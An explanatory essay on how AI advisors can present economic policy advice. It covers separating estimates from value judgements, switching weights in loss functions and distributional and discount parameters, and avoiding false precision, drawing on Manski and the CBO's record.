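# How AI Advisors Should Present Contested Economic Choices and Uncertain Models

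## Economic advice, its uncertainties and the use of AI to give it

Economic policy advisors tell governments and central banks what a change in a tax, an interest rate or a tariff would probably do, and sometimes recommend an option. Economists in ministries, central banks and universities have done this work for generations. General AI models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can now do a version of it in seconds, and officials already use them for parts of it. An AI advisor is any AI model, general or specialised, that someone asks to inform or recommend an economic policy decision.

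Suppose a finance minister asks an AI advisor: "Should I cut income tax by one percentage point?" It replies: "Yes. The cut would raise output by 0.63 percent and leave most households better off." The 0.63 percent is an estimate that could be wrong. It also depends on a model of the economy in which households spend a good part of the money, and economists disagree about whether that model is right. Recommending the cut because most households gain also means giving less weight to the losses of the minority, who may rely on services that the tax paid for, and no data could show that this weighting is correct. None of this appears in the reply, so the minister cannot tell which part to check with her economists and which part to decide for herself.

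### The basic terms

An *estimate* is a claim about how things are or what a policy would do, such as "The tax cut will create 40,000 jobs", that evidence could in principle show to be wrong. A *value judgement* is a claim about which outcomes matter and how much, and evidence alone cannot settle it. An example is the view that one job for an unemployed person is worth more than slightly higher pay for ten people in work.

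Suppose an economy produces 1,000 billion a year and a tax cut costs the treasury 10 billion. Economists call the extra output per unit of tax cut the multiplier. If the multiplier is 0.4, the cut adds 4 billion, or 0.4 percent of output. If it is 1, the cut adds 10 billion, or 1 percent. An economist who accepts the structure of this model but doesn't know where between 0.4 and 1 the multiplier lies faces *parameter uncertainty*, which is doubt about the size of an effect within an accepted model.

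*Model uncertainty* is doubt about which model of the economy is right. In a rival model, households expect the government to raise taxes later to repay what it borrows now, so they save the money and spending does not rise. Any gain in output must then come from people choosing to work more at the lower tax rate, and that effect has its own size and timing. The minister cannot see this possibility in the range of 0.4 to 1, because the range came from a model that rules it out.

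The two models come from different schools, or groups of economists who share assumptions about how the economy works. Keynesians expect a tax cut in a slump to raise output by raising spending, while new classical economists start from households that plan far ahead and prices that adjust quickly. Many working economists borrow from both.

*False precision* means stating a result more exactly than the evidence allows, as the model did with "0.63 percent" when anything from 0.4 to 1 was plausible even within its own framework. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20 percent chance of recession on fifty occasions, a recession should follow about ten times. A single forecast reveals almost nothing about calibration, so judging it requires a long record.

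### Who decides what

In most rich countries, a committee at the central bank decides monetary policy, mainly by setting a short-term interest rate. Fiscal policy covers taxes, public spending and borrowing. Typically a finance minister proposes it and a parliament votes on it. Trade policy covers trade agreements and tariffs, which are taxes on imports. The split of power over trade between government and legislature varies by country. The US Constitution, for instance, gives Congress the power to set tariffs, and Congress has passed part of that power to the president by statute.

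Central bankers work towards a goal that somebody else has set. In Britain, the law names price stability as the goal and the government defines it, currently as 2 percent inflation. According to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), its Monetary Policy Committee voted 5–4 in February 2026 to hold the interest rate at 3.75 percent, with the minority preferring a cut to 3.5 percent. All nine members had the same target and the same staff analysis. The Bank also accepts that, after a shock, trying to keep inflation at target may cause undesirable swings in output. The target does not specify how much lost output to tolerate for a faster return to 2 percent, so the members have to decide.

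A finance minister has far more room than a central banker to choose her goals. She can favour growth, a smaller public debt, lower poverty or the voters of a particular region, and she answers for the choice at elections. An AI model advising a central banker can take the main goal from the law, but the law usually doesn't set one for a minister who asks whether to cut a tax, so a model that simply answers "yes" has ranked the goals for her.

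### What officials use AI for

Institutions report widespread use of AI. The SEACEN Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026), from a research and training body for Asian central banks, puts adoption in its region at 89 percent. A figure like that covers uses as different as fraud filters and chatbots, and it is little evidence of how widely AI is used for advice.

The Federal Reserve Board's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* goes use by use. The Board, which oversees the US central bank, estimates that between 1,001 and 5,000 people there use chatbots to write first drafts of documents and briefings, improve prose, summarise long reports and produce code. US officials regard such uses as routine across government: the *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) allows an agency to report a widely used tool once, however many of its offices have it. The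 Board then lists nearly forty individual systems. One, in service since 2019, puts a probability on an economic event in the next twelve months. Another turns the Beige Book, the Fed's collection of business reports from around the country, into a measure of supply bottlenecks. None of them recommends an interest rate. Only two count as generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, and they transcribe body-camera footage and answer staff questions about benefits. (Anyone looking for the next edition should know that since 30 October 2026 the Federal Reserve Board (2026) has called AI "super intelligence" on its pages, following an executive order.)

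Australia's central bank is the most explicit about the limits it places on AI. Its governor, Bullock, said in a 2025 speech, *Technology and the Future of Central Banking at the RBA*, that "we are not using AI to formulate or set monetary policy". Staff have a chatbot that uses nearly 20,000 of the bank's own analytical documents to answer policy questions, and a tool that searches notes from more than 22,000 conversations with businesses. When researchers added indicators from those notes to their models, the models forecast wage growth better than a standard equation linking wages to unemployment. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *AI Transparency Statement* describes one area of use as "analysis supporting staff who advise decision makers". In that use, the software is two steps away from the decision, and a member of staff checks its output in between.

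Other central banks use AI more directly in forecasting. In a text republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber in New York, the European Central Bank describes a machine-learning model that forecasts inflation and assesses the risks around those forecasts. The bank has used the model in preparing monetary policy since the end of 2022. Huw Pill, the Bank of England's chief economist, told Moneyfacts that the rate-setting committee uses AI and real-time data to assess the economy (*Huw Pill warns economy is getting tougher to predict*, 2026).

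The newest tools do some of the economist's own work. *MaRCo@BIS* (Perez-Cruz, 2026) sets up an off-the-shelf AI coding agent to run econometric analysis for central bankers. Perez-Cruz works at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own and use as a research centre. The agent works from written workflows and a verified dictionary of standard model specifications. The dictionary matters because choosing a specification means choosing a model of the economy, and an agent that chose freely could settle a question of model uncertainty without anyone noticing.

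### Where drafting ends and advising begins

A chatbot asked to tidy an official's memo works from a conclusion the official has already reached, but one asked which interest rate to set may supply the conclusion itself. The Bank of England's *The Bank's artificial intelligence (AI) strategy* (2025) has terms for two uses of the second kind. "Decision augmentation" is the use of AI to recommend a decision or several alternatives, and "decision automation" removes human involvement altogether. The Bank wants to build products for augmentation and, where appropriate, for automating specific tasks. Its examples include pricing models and fraud detection, but not setting interest rates.

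In practice, the line between summarising and advising blurs. Federal Reserve staff use a general-purpose assistant to summarise the key themes of background papers before a meeting, according to PYMNTS's *Federal Reserve Powers Internal Operations With New General-Purpose AI*. If a paper gives a multiplier of 0.4 to 1 and the summary keeps only the midpoint, the reader enters the meeting with a more certain estimate than the paper's economists gave. In a milder case, Bundesbank president Joachim Nagel uses AI to check whether his speeches strike the right balance between hints of higher and lower rates, according to Reuters' *Bundesbank chief uses AI to check dovish-hawkish balance in speeches* (2025). Some investment banks use their own AI tools to predict the next rate move from the same speeches, so an edit for tone could shift expectations of policy.

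*When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* (Mustacchi, 2026) discusses who answers for a judgement when AI has shaped the information behind it. Formally, the committee or the minister does, but they can only answer for choices they know somebody made. If a different version of an AI output could have changed the decision, that output therefore deserves the same scrutiny as advice, however an inventory classifies it.

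### How an AI advisor differs from a human one

Many clients consult the same few models. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed financial firms and their regulators between October 2025 and January 2026 (covered by PYMNTS and Global News). Of all respondents, 69 percent relied on OpenAI, just over half used Google's models, and a little more than a third used Anthropic's. The survey was about finance, but ministries presumably choose from much the same models.

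When ministries rely on the same AI supplier, their errors are less likely to cancel out. If ten economists make unrelated mistakes of similar size, the average of their estimates typically misses by only about a third as much as one economist's estimate, because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of estimates. Ten ministries that put the same question to the same model may all get the same mistake. If the model's multiplier is too high, all ten will be too keen on tax cuts in the same year. The developer's rules about what the model may recommend also apply to all ten.

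Central bank researchers Araujo, Bruno and colleagues warn in *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking* that homogenised content could lead to correlated decisions and so to stress across the financial system. The Bank of England is running tests on "herding" by AI agents in financial markets, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Human economists also herd, since they read the same textbooks and attend the same seminars, but AI advisors probably do so much more.

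An AI advisor also writes fluently about any subject. A trade economist asked about pension reform will probably hesitate or name a colleague, and a minister learns to read those hesitations. A general model can write equally polished paragraphs on trade and pensions, so the minister can't tell from the prose where its knowledge is thin. Araujo and colleagues list false but plausible answers as a significant limitation of general models. They recommend tying answers to a checked set of documents, which makes the sources traceable. This helps less with the minister's question than with facts, because the documents may all be accurate and still support different answers.

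Lastly, general AI models, unlike some purpose-built ones, have no published record of economic forecasts to be judged by. EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) reports that a machine-learning model's forecasts of quarterly output at the Czech National Bank missed by 0.22 percentage points on average, against 0.21 for the bank's economists. But that model forecasts only Czech output, and a minister who asks a chatbot about income tax has no comparable figure to look up. She will not get one soon, because developers replace their models before the effects of a tax cut show up in the statistics.

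Testing a model on past data is an obvious substitute, but it can mislead. For *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB*, Czech National Bank staff asked two language models, OpenAI o1 and Grok 2, to forecast Czech inflation a year ahead from each quarter between the start of 2019 and the third quarter of 2024. A model trained on text from 2023 may already have been trained on the inflation figures for 2022, and a good score would then reflect memory. Researchers call this data leakage. *Teaching to the Test*, by Dunn, Meade and colleagues, studies it using minutes of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee.

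Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in *FOMC In Silico*, partly avoid this problem. They built a group of AI agents, each representing a member of the Federal Open Market Committee, and had it predict the outcome of 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026. The average error was 8.3 basis points, or 0.083 of a percentage point. Accuracy was similar before and after the model's training data ended, which suggests that memory does not explain the result. But predicting the committee's decisions is different from advising it on what it should do. In 2021 the committee held rates near zero while inflation climbed to 7 percent, and agents that forecast "hold" at every meeting that year would have scored perfectly whether or not that was the right policy.

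## Separating estimates from value judgements

Predicting what a committee will do and judging what it should do are separate tasks, and philosophers distinguished them long before economists did. David Hume remarked in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Facts about a tax cut imply that a government should make it only when combined with a premise about what is worth having. Economists call estimates *positive* statements because they concern what is, and value judgements *normative* statements because they concern what ought to be.

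In a 1904 essay on objectivity in social science, the sociologist Max Weber used the distinction between estimates and value judgements to describe the social scientist's role. A social scientist can tell a politician which means would achieve her goal, what else those means would cause, and whether two of her goals conflict. It is up to the politician to decide whether the goal is worth the consequences.

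The best-known version of this distinction in economics comes from Robbins's *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), which placed a "logical gulf" between the two kinds of statement. Davis's *Robbins, Textbooks, and the Extreme Value Neutrality View* traces the gulf back to Hume. Later economists often took Robbins to mean that they should keep values out of policy advice altogether, which seems to be a misreading. Mongin (2018) points out that Robbins was recognising an impossibility more than issuing a ban. Colander's *What Was "It" that Robbins Was Defining?* argues that Robbins wanted value judgements kept out of the science but thought applied policy work had to include them.

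In a 1953 essay on positive economics, Milton Friedman guessed that disinterested citizens, at least in the West, disagree about policy mostly because they predict different consequences, not because they hold different values. In his example of the minimum wage, both sides want workers to earn a living wage but disagree about whether a legal minimum delivers it or destroys jobs. If he was right, better estimates would settle most disputes. But economists have since published hundreds of studies of minimum wages and still disagree, and there is some evidence that researchers' politics influence their estimates.

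The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal challenged the distinction on different grounds. In a 1930 book, he argued that political ideology had entered economic theory through the ideas of value, freedom and "collective housekeeping", which treats a nation as one household with a shared budget. Caldas and Neves find his argument at that stage strikingly close to Robbins's, and describe how he later changed his mind about whether economics could be free of values. By the time of *An American Dilemma* (1944), his study of race in the United States, he warned that even technical terms such as "equilibrium", "balance" and "normal" often imply approval of the existing order. Values also affect what economists choose to study. An economist who asks what a benefit costs the treasury will produce different facts from one who asks what it does for children, though all the facts in both reports may be correct.

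Myrdal's remedy was to state the values openly. He wrote in *An American Dilemma* that because people in a society hold incompatible values, the investigator should ideally work with several alternative sets of them, each leading to its own practical plan. Each plan is in effect a conditional recommendation of the form "if you give this goal at least this weight, choose this policy."

### Finding the weight that changes the answer

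An AI advisor can follow Myrdal's advice in four steps. It lists the outcomes people might care about, estimates each outcome under every option, states how much weight each outcome gets, and finds the weight at which the preferred option changes.

Suppose a central bank must either hold its interest rate or raise it. Two outcomes matter, both measured in percentage points. The inflation gap is the distance between inflation and its target. The unemployment gap is the distance between the unemployment rate and the lowest rate the economy can sustain without pushing inflation up. Suppose holding the interest rate would leave an inflation gap of 1.0 and no unemployment gap, while raising it would leave an inflation gap of 0.5 and an unemployment gap of 0.8.

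Economists often combine such outcomes in a loss function, a formula that gives each option a score for how bad its results are:

L = (inflation gap)² + λ(unemployment gap)²

The policy weight on unemployment is λ (lambda). Holding gives L = 1.0² + λ × 0² = 1.0, whatever λ is. Raising gives L = 0.5² + λ × 0.8² = 0.25 + 0.64λ. The two scores are equal when 0.64λ = 0.75, so raising is better when λ is below about 1.17 and holding is better when it is above.

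At λ = 1, a one-point gap in unemployment is as bad as a one-point gap in inflation, and raising is slightly better, with a loss of 0.89 against 1.0 for holding. At λ = 2, the loss from raising is 1.53, and holding is clearly better. Few ministers or central bankers have a value of λ in mind, so the advisor should translate it. Because the formula squares the gaps, a weight of 1.17 means that one point of excess unemployment is as bad as about 1.08 points of excess inflation (the square root of 1.17). A banker can say whether she thinks unemployment is worse than that. The advisor can stop there, like the "honest broker" of political science, who lays out options, or go on to recommend one.

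British officials already use the same arithmetic. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising policies, requires analysts to calculate at least the "switching values" of the preferred option, meaning how far a key variable would have to move before the option stopped being good value. Analysts typically do this for quantities such as building costs or demand for a service, but they could do the same for a policy weight.

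The switching weight depends on the estimates behind it. If the rate rise could open an unemployment gap of anywhere from 0.6 to 1.0, the switching weight ranges from 2.08 (0.75 ÷ 0.36) down to 0.75 (0.75 ÷ 1.0). A banker whose λ is 0.5 should raise the rate if the true gap is anywhere in that range, and one whose λ is 3 should hold. A better estimate is worth getting only if the banker's λ lies between 0.75 and 2.08. Two committee members who vote differently may have different weights, or the same weight and different forecasts. The chair can find out by asking each of them for their weight and forecast.

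Stating λ does not reveal every value judgement in the formula, because squaring the gaps is one too. It makes a two-point gap four times as bad as a one-point gap, so the formula favours several small misses over one large one. If the advisor adds up the unsquared gaps instead, holding scores 1.0, raising scores 0.5 + 0.8λ, and the switching weight falls to about 0.63. With the same forecasts, a banker who considers one point of unemployment as bad as one point of inflation should raise the rate under the squared formula but hold it under the unsquared one. Squaring also treats misses in both directions alike, so unusually low unemployment counts as a loss even if inflation stays on target. Many people would reject that judgement.

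Some economists would say λ, the weight on output, is itself an estimate. Michael Woodford and others derived it mathematically from the wellbeing of households in a model economy. It is far below one in the textbook model but can be near one in richer models, so the result depends heavily on the model. It also depends on a value judgement about whose wellbeing counts and how to add it up. In the simplest of these models, everyone works slightly fewer hours in a slump and nobody loses a job. A minister who cares particularly about people who do lose their jobs has no reason to accept the resulting λ.

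### Weights in tax and spending decisions

A central bank's loss function compares outcomes for the whole economy, but a finance minister also has to compare people. Suppose her income tax cut would leave a household on £60,000 better off by £250 a year, and would cost a household on £30,000 services worth £100. The total gain is £150. A minister who thinks £100 matters more to the poorer household may still oppose the cut, and distributional weights let her say how much more:

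weight = (reference income ÷ household income)^ε

The parameter ε (epsilon) measures aversion to inequality. At ε = 0, every pound counts the same. At ε = 1, a pound counts twice as much for someone with half the income, and higher values widen the difference. Using £60,000 as the reference income fixes the richer household's weight at 1, so the weighted result is 250 − 100 × 2^ε.

*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review that HM Treasury commissioned, reports that the Treasury has used ε = 1.3 for its weights. The review recommends 1.25. In the United States, the Biden administration's 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the federal instructions for weighing the costs and benefits of regulations, allowed agencies to apply weights with ε = 1.4.

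| ε | Weight on the poorer household | Weighted result of the tax cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 1.00 | +£150 |
| 1.25 (Freeman and Groom) | 2.38 | +£12 |
| 1.3 (Green Book) | 2.46 | +£4 |
| 1.4 (Circular A-4, 2023) | 2.64 | −£14 |

The switching value is about 1.32, so the cut passes under the British parameter and fails under the American one, even though the estimates of its effects are the same. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the withdrawal of the 2023 circular, which had set the American figure, and the return of the 2003 version, under which agencies describe who gains and loses but add up dollars without weights. The evidence on what a dollar is worth to different people had hardly changed since 2023.

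The parameter ε is partly an estimate and partly a value judgement. Researchers try to measure how quickly extra money loses its effect on wellbeing as people get richer, and Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective at assessing* (2025) presents the weights this way, as a correction that makes each dollar stand for the same amount of welfare. But Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues that no objective method exists for comparing wellbeing between people. Every technique for estimating ε needs strong assumptions, so somebody has to choose the weights by judgement. Researchers also know little about the value of money at very low and very high incomes, so analysts cap the weights at income thresholds. The think tank itself acknowledges that these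 thresholds are "an arbitrary choice", and moving them sometimes changes the result noticeably.

Adding up unweighted pounds is still a value judgement, because it means choosing ε = 0. A respectable argument for that choice is that each project should maximise total gains and the tax system should share them out. This works for a bridge if the gains really are shared out. The argument is much weaker for a tax cut, because it relies on taxes to do the sharing.

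Discount rates do for time what ε does for income. They tell analysts how much less a benefit counts because it arrives later. In its February 2026 guidance, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the Treasury built its rate, r, from four numbers:

r = δ + μg + L = 0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1% = 3.5%

Here L is an allowance for catastrophic and systemic risk, not the loss function. The growth rate of consumption per person, g, is an estimate. The parameter μ (mu) has the same role as ε, but between generations. If people in 2056 will be richer than people today, an extra pound will matter less to them. Pure time preference, δ (delta), gives future wellbeing less weight merely because it is in the future, and is the clearest value judgement of the four.

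A difference of half a percentage point in the discount rate can change whether a project is worth funding. A flood barrier that costs £380 now and saves £1,000 in thirty years fails a cost-benefit test at 3.5 percent, where the saving is worth £356 today, but passes at 3 percent, where it is worth £412. The result changes at about 3.3 percent. The UK government made this same cut to its headline rate, from 3.5 to 3 percent, in its autumn 2026 Budget, as the University of York (2026) reported.

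One can lower the discount rate from 3.5 to 3 percent by changing either a value judgement or estimates. Setting δ to zero, on the grounds that people born later matter just as much, lowers the rate by half a point. Freeman and Groom kept δ at 0.5 percent. They lowered expected growth to 1.5 percent, raised μ to 1.25 and subtracted half a point for the chance of rare economic disasters, which gave 1.875 percent. After comparing this with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance, they settled on 2 percent and added 1 percent for the risk of a typical project. An AI advisor that reports only "a discount rate of 3 percent" doesn't tell a minister which kind of change produced it, and the minister could easily accept one and reject the other.

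In its February guidance, HM Treasury told analysts to repeat any appraisal that looks more than fifty years ahead with pure time preference (δ) removed from the discount rate. This followed the economist Nicholas Stern's argument that pure time preference is indefensible when a policy irreversibly takes wealth from future people. Freeman and Groom want to replace this practice with one rate for each level of risk and length of project, and to publish the undiscounted benefits year by year so that people can discuss fairness separately. They have a point for a government that appraises thousands of projects, since departments could otherwise pick whichever rate favours their own scheme. But when a minister asks an AI advisor about a single long-lived decision, the advisor can use the official rate as its default and add one sentence giving the rate at which the answer would change.

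### Values inside factual sentences

A value judgement can be hidden in the wording of a result, with no explicit parameter to reveal it. The earlier reply that a tax cut would "leave most households better off" uses the number of households that gain as its indicator. This ignores how much each household gains or loses, so a policy that gives 60 percent of households £10 and takes £500 from the rest would fit the same description. Total output, the median income and the income of the poorest tenth are also reasonable indicators. A policy can raise one while lowering another, so an advisor that reports only one is making a value judgement about what counts as success.

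The baseline, which is what the analyst compares the policy with, can change a result just as much. *Distributional impact of tax and welfare policies* (2025), from the Irish research institute ESRI, estimates that Ireland's Budget for 2026 left average household income 1.3 percent lower than if taxes and benefits had risen with prices, and 1.9 percent lower than if they had risen with expected wages. Both figures are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether the state owes people on benefits the same purchasing power as last year or a constant share of rising prosperity. Against a baseline of frozen cash amounts, which politicians like to use when presenting a budget, the loss would be smaller than either figure or might become a gain.

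Estimates that cover too short a period often also leave out some of the people affected. HM Treasury's *Impact on households* (2026), published with the autumn Budget, uses its main charts to show how that Budget's measures affect UK households in a single year, 2027–28. The analysis leaves out business taxes, the minimum wage, the effects of government borrowing and everyone who lives abroad. A tax cut funded by borrowing would therefore appear as a gain to households, while the people who later repay the debt would not appear. The Treasury lists these exclusions on the first page, so readers can allow for them. A chatbot that summarises the charts in one line and omits the list could mislead its users.

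Word choice can also imply a value judgement. Economists call any change in behaviour that a tax causes, compared with an untaxed market, a "distortion", but most other people take the word to mean that something has gone wrong. A cigarette tax distorts behaviour in the economist's sense, yet governments levy it because it reduces smoking. Instead of calling an effect a distortion, the advisor can write "people would work about 1 percent fewer hours" and let the minister decide whether that is bad. "Fair" is even more troublesome, because it can mean that everyone pays the same amount, pays the same share of income, or bears the same hardship, and these call for quite different taxes. If a minister asks whether a tax is fair, an advisor should say how fair it is in each sense. Advisors should take the same care with "tax relief", "burden" and "sound finances".

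### The cost of being wrong

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science, because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. Anyone who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. By Rudner's argument, an advisor would still be making value judgements after handing λ, ε and δ to the minister and cleaning up its wording.

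The argument applies directly to economic advice. Say an advisor puts the chance that a tax cut pushes inflation well above target at 15 percent. Should it write "the cut will not cause an inflation problem"? If p is the probability of the problem, a warning is worth giving when

p × (cost of a missed problem) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

If a missed problem is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for a warning is 20 percent and the advisor should reassure the minister. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent and the advisor should warn her. An advisor who flatly says "will not" has decided for her how bad one mistake is compared with the other, and she has no way of noticing.

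Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and leave the decision to whoever bears the consequences. In the example, the advisor writes "15 percent", and the minister and a central banker with different worries each apply their own threshold. This is good advice, and it solves the simplest version of the problem. But Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports 15 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 15 percent. Jeffrey answered that believing something to a degree is different from accepting a claim about that degree. That may be right about beliefs, but an advisor has to write down a number, which means deciding at some point to stop checking it.

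Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in 2000 by examining the choices researchers make before they report a probability. They choose methods, classify borderline cases and discard odd observations, and each choice makes some errors more likely than others. Her examples came from studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical, in which pathologists had disagreed about whether the same slides of rat liver showed cancer. Similarly, an economist who estimates the effect of a tax cut has to decide whether to keep the pandemic years in the data, and the 15 percent may depend on that decision. In her 2009 book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, Douglas argued that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but must never replace evidence. Someone who thinks a tax cut is unjust therefore has reason to check the case for it carefully, but not to believe that it won't work.

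In 2013 Gregor Betz defended the older ideal, arguing that researchers can avoid value-laden choices by weakening their claims until no reasonable person would doubt them. If the evidence can't support "output will rise by 0.7 percent", it may support "output will rise by 0.4 to 1 percent if households spend much of the money", or, if that is still too strong, "a rise of 1 percent is possible". Nobody needs to weigh the consequences of error before accepting a claim that secure. But hedging can also make a claim less useful. "Output will change by between minus 3 and plus 3 percent" is nearly certain but useless to a minister, and deciding how much precision to give up for greater certainty means weighing what she needs against the harm of misleading her.

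Rudner's conclusion therefore holds only in part. Jeffrey and Betz show that an advisor can leave the largest value judgements, including the threshold for acting, to the decision-maker by giving probabilities and ranges. Douglas is right that the choice of methods still involves some value judgements. Their importance varies greatly from case to case, and can be measured with the switching weight. In the interest rate example, if one defensible treatment of the data gives an unemployment gap of 0.6 and another gives 1.0, a banker with a λ of 1 needs to know about the choice, because it reverses her decision. If both treatments left the switching weight near 1.17, she could ignore the choice. An AI advisor with the data still has to judge which methods are defensible, but it can rerun an estimate under dozens of them in minutes, which few ministry teams ever had time to do, and tell her which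 choices would change her decision.

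## Stating ranges and avoiding false precision

When several defensible methods give different estimates, it is natural to report a range, but economists who advise governments mostly report one number. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has argued against this habit for decades. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2011) uses "incredible certitude" for firm predictions that rest on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe.

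Data alone never show what a policy would do, so an analyst has to add assumptions. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions, but under Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility, "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions ..." In the tax cut example, an economist who assumes only that the multiplier lies between 0.4 and 1 has to give a range for output. If she assumes it is exactly 0.63, she can predict a rise of 0.63 percent, but few colleagues will believe the assumption.

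### Six kinds of incredible certitude

*Conventional certitude* is a prediction that people generally accept as true but that may be false. Manski's main example comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that gives the US Congress cost estimates for bills. In March 2010, CBO told Congress that President Obama's health care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Its 25-page letter included no margin of error, and newspapers reported the figure as fact. An AI advisor that searches for the figure today will find it in many places, but all of them rely on the same estimate.

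Three days later, CBO's former director Douglas Holtz-Eakin wrote that the reform would raise deficits by $562 billion. He had replaced CBO's assumptions with his own, without finding a mistake in its arithmetic, and was just as certain of the result. Manski calls this *dueling certitudes*. It still happens. The *Trump CEA Projections Tracker* from CRFB, a Washington budget watchdog, lists official estimates of the 2025 tax law's cost through 2034 that range from $1.8 trillion to $4.2 trillion.

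*Conflating science and advocacy* means picking assumptions to reach a conclusion chosen in advance. Manski's example is Milton Friedman's 1955 essay on school vouchers, which cited no evidence on how school finance affects education. Friedman answered the objection that private schools might deepen class divisions by saying it was "not at all clear" they would. That reply puts the burden of proof on public schools, and a defender of public schools could just as easily put it on vouchers.

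*Wishful extrapolation* means assuming without good reason that what happened in one setting will happen in another. Economists who ran welfare reform experiments in the 1980s reported average results for participants and said little about whether people elsewhere would respond the same way.

*Illogical certitude* comes from errors of reasoning. After a 1977 study of twins suggested that genes strongly influence earnings, the psychologist Hans Eysenck said Britain's royal commission on the distribution of income and wealth might as well disband. The economist Arthur Goldberger answered that, by the same logic, a commission on eyeglasses should disband if poor eyesight were genetic. A more common error is to conclude that a minimum wage rise caused no job losses because a study found no statistically significant ones. The study may have been too small to detect them.

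The last type is *media overreach*. In July 2010 the *New York Times* reported on its front page that an outstanding kindergarten teacher was worth about $320,000 a year in her pupils' future earnings. The only public source was a set of conference slides that were too brief for anyone to check the estimate. Manski's types also appear outside budgets and schools. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) finds incredible certitude throughout the American debate on climate change.

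### Why Congress gets a single number

CBO is a hard case for both Manski and his critics because it is careful and open about uncertainty but still gives single numbers. In a primer on uncertainty, CBO (2025) explains that its cost estimates are specific amounts from the middle of the distribution of likely outcomes. Manski commented on an early draft of the primer. Sometimes the agency clearly has enough information to give a range. For example, when the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that states could choose whether to expand Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, CBO weighed the probabilities of various outcomes and then aimed for an estimate in the middle.

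The $138 billion saving was a small difference between large sums, which a reader can't tell from the single figure. The new insurance coverage alone would cost $940 billion, so if that cost were 15 percent higher and nothing else changed, the whole saving would disappear. CBO did give a range for the decade after 2019, of a quarter to half a percent of GDP. Manski sees no reason to treat the second decade as uncertain but not the first.

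Douglas Elmendorf, who signed that letter as CBO's director, later gave the best defence of the practice in *Communicating Uncertainty in Budgetary and Economic Estimates* (2014). He pointed out that Congress needs one figure per bill to enforce its budget rules. Most of CBO's models don't readily produce ranges, and working them out takes time. Ranges can also confuse the debate, because people quote whichever end they prefer. CBO does publish ranges for some questions. In 2014 it estimated that a federal minimum wage of $10.10 would reduce employment by 500,000 jobs, with a likely range from almost none to 1 million.

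Manski suggests that CBO could publish a low and a high score for each bill and keep an official number between them for the budget rules. When he wrote, British departments already had to give upper and lower bounds for the costs and benefits of proposed laws, and the Bank of England had published its inflation forecasts as probabilities in fan charts since 1996. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) accepts that accounting needs agreed point estimates, but he says the people who produce them should not treat them as free of error.

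Manski's argument is more convincing. The budget rules justify having an official number but are weak grounds for publishing only that number. They give an AI advisor no reason to leave out the range, and the advisor can also rerun a model far more easily than CBO's staff could in 2014. Both CBO and the advisor risk being quoted selectively, so the advisor should put the central estimate and the range in the same sentence: "The rise would eliminate about 500,000 jobs, but the loss could be close to zero or as high as 1 million."

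### CBO's record

CBO also reports its projection errors. *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) compares the agency's June 2024 projections, adjusted for later laws, with actual results.

| | Projected | Actual | Error | Average past error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4,900bn | $5,235bn | 6% too low | 6% |
| Spending | $6,895bn | $7,016bn | 2% too low | 3% |
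| Deficit | $1,996bn | $1,782bn | 0.7% of GDP too high | 1.1% of GDP |

The deficit error was fairly small partly because revenue and spending both exceeded the projection, and the two errors offset each other. The worst error on a single tax was for customs duties, which brought in $195 billion against a projected $76 billion. Nearly all of that gap came from tariffs the Trump administration introduced from February 2025. CBO had not tried to predict them, because its projections assume that current policy continues.

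This record covers the whole budget, not the estimates for individual bills, and accuracy on one doesn't guarantee accuracy on the other. Nobody can observe what deficits would have been without the 2010 health reform, so nobody can say how far off the $138 billion estimate was. Occasionally, part of an estimate can be checked against a recorded figure. For example, the saving the government recorded from the student loan changes in the 2025 tax and spending law was $23 billion smaller than CBO had projected.

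### What a confidence interval leaves out

Suppose an AI advisor forecasts that the economy will grow by 2.83 percent next year. At least six kinds of error can affect that number, and a standard confidence interval allows for only some of them.

| Source of error | How it affects the 2.83 percent | In a standard confidence interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Data revision | Statisticians later change the growth figure for last quarter, where the forecast starts | No |
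| Sampling | Surveys reach only some households and firms | Yes |
| Parameters | The multiplier is higher or lower than the model's estimate | Only the part due to limited data |
| Model choice | Households save a tax cut that the model expects them to spend | No |
| Policy assumptions | The government raises tariffs that the forecast held constant | No |
| Structural change | Firms start to hire or invest differently from how they did in the data | No |

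A 90 percent confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 90 percent of repeated samples, provided the model is right, so it measures sampling error. A prediction interval is wider because it also allows for ordinary shocks, such as a jump in oil prices, but it still assumes the model is right.

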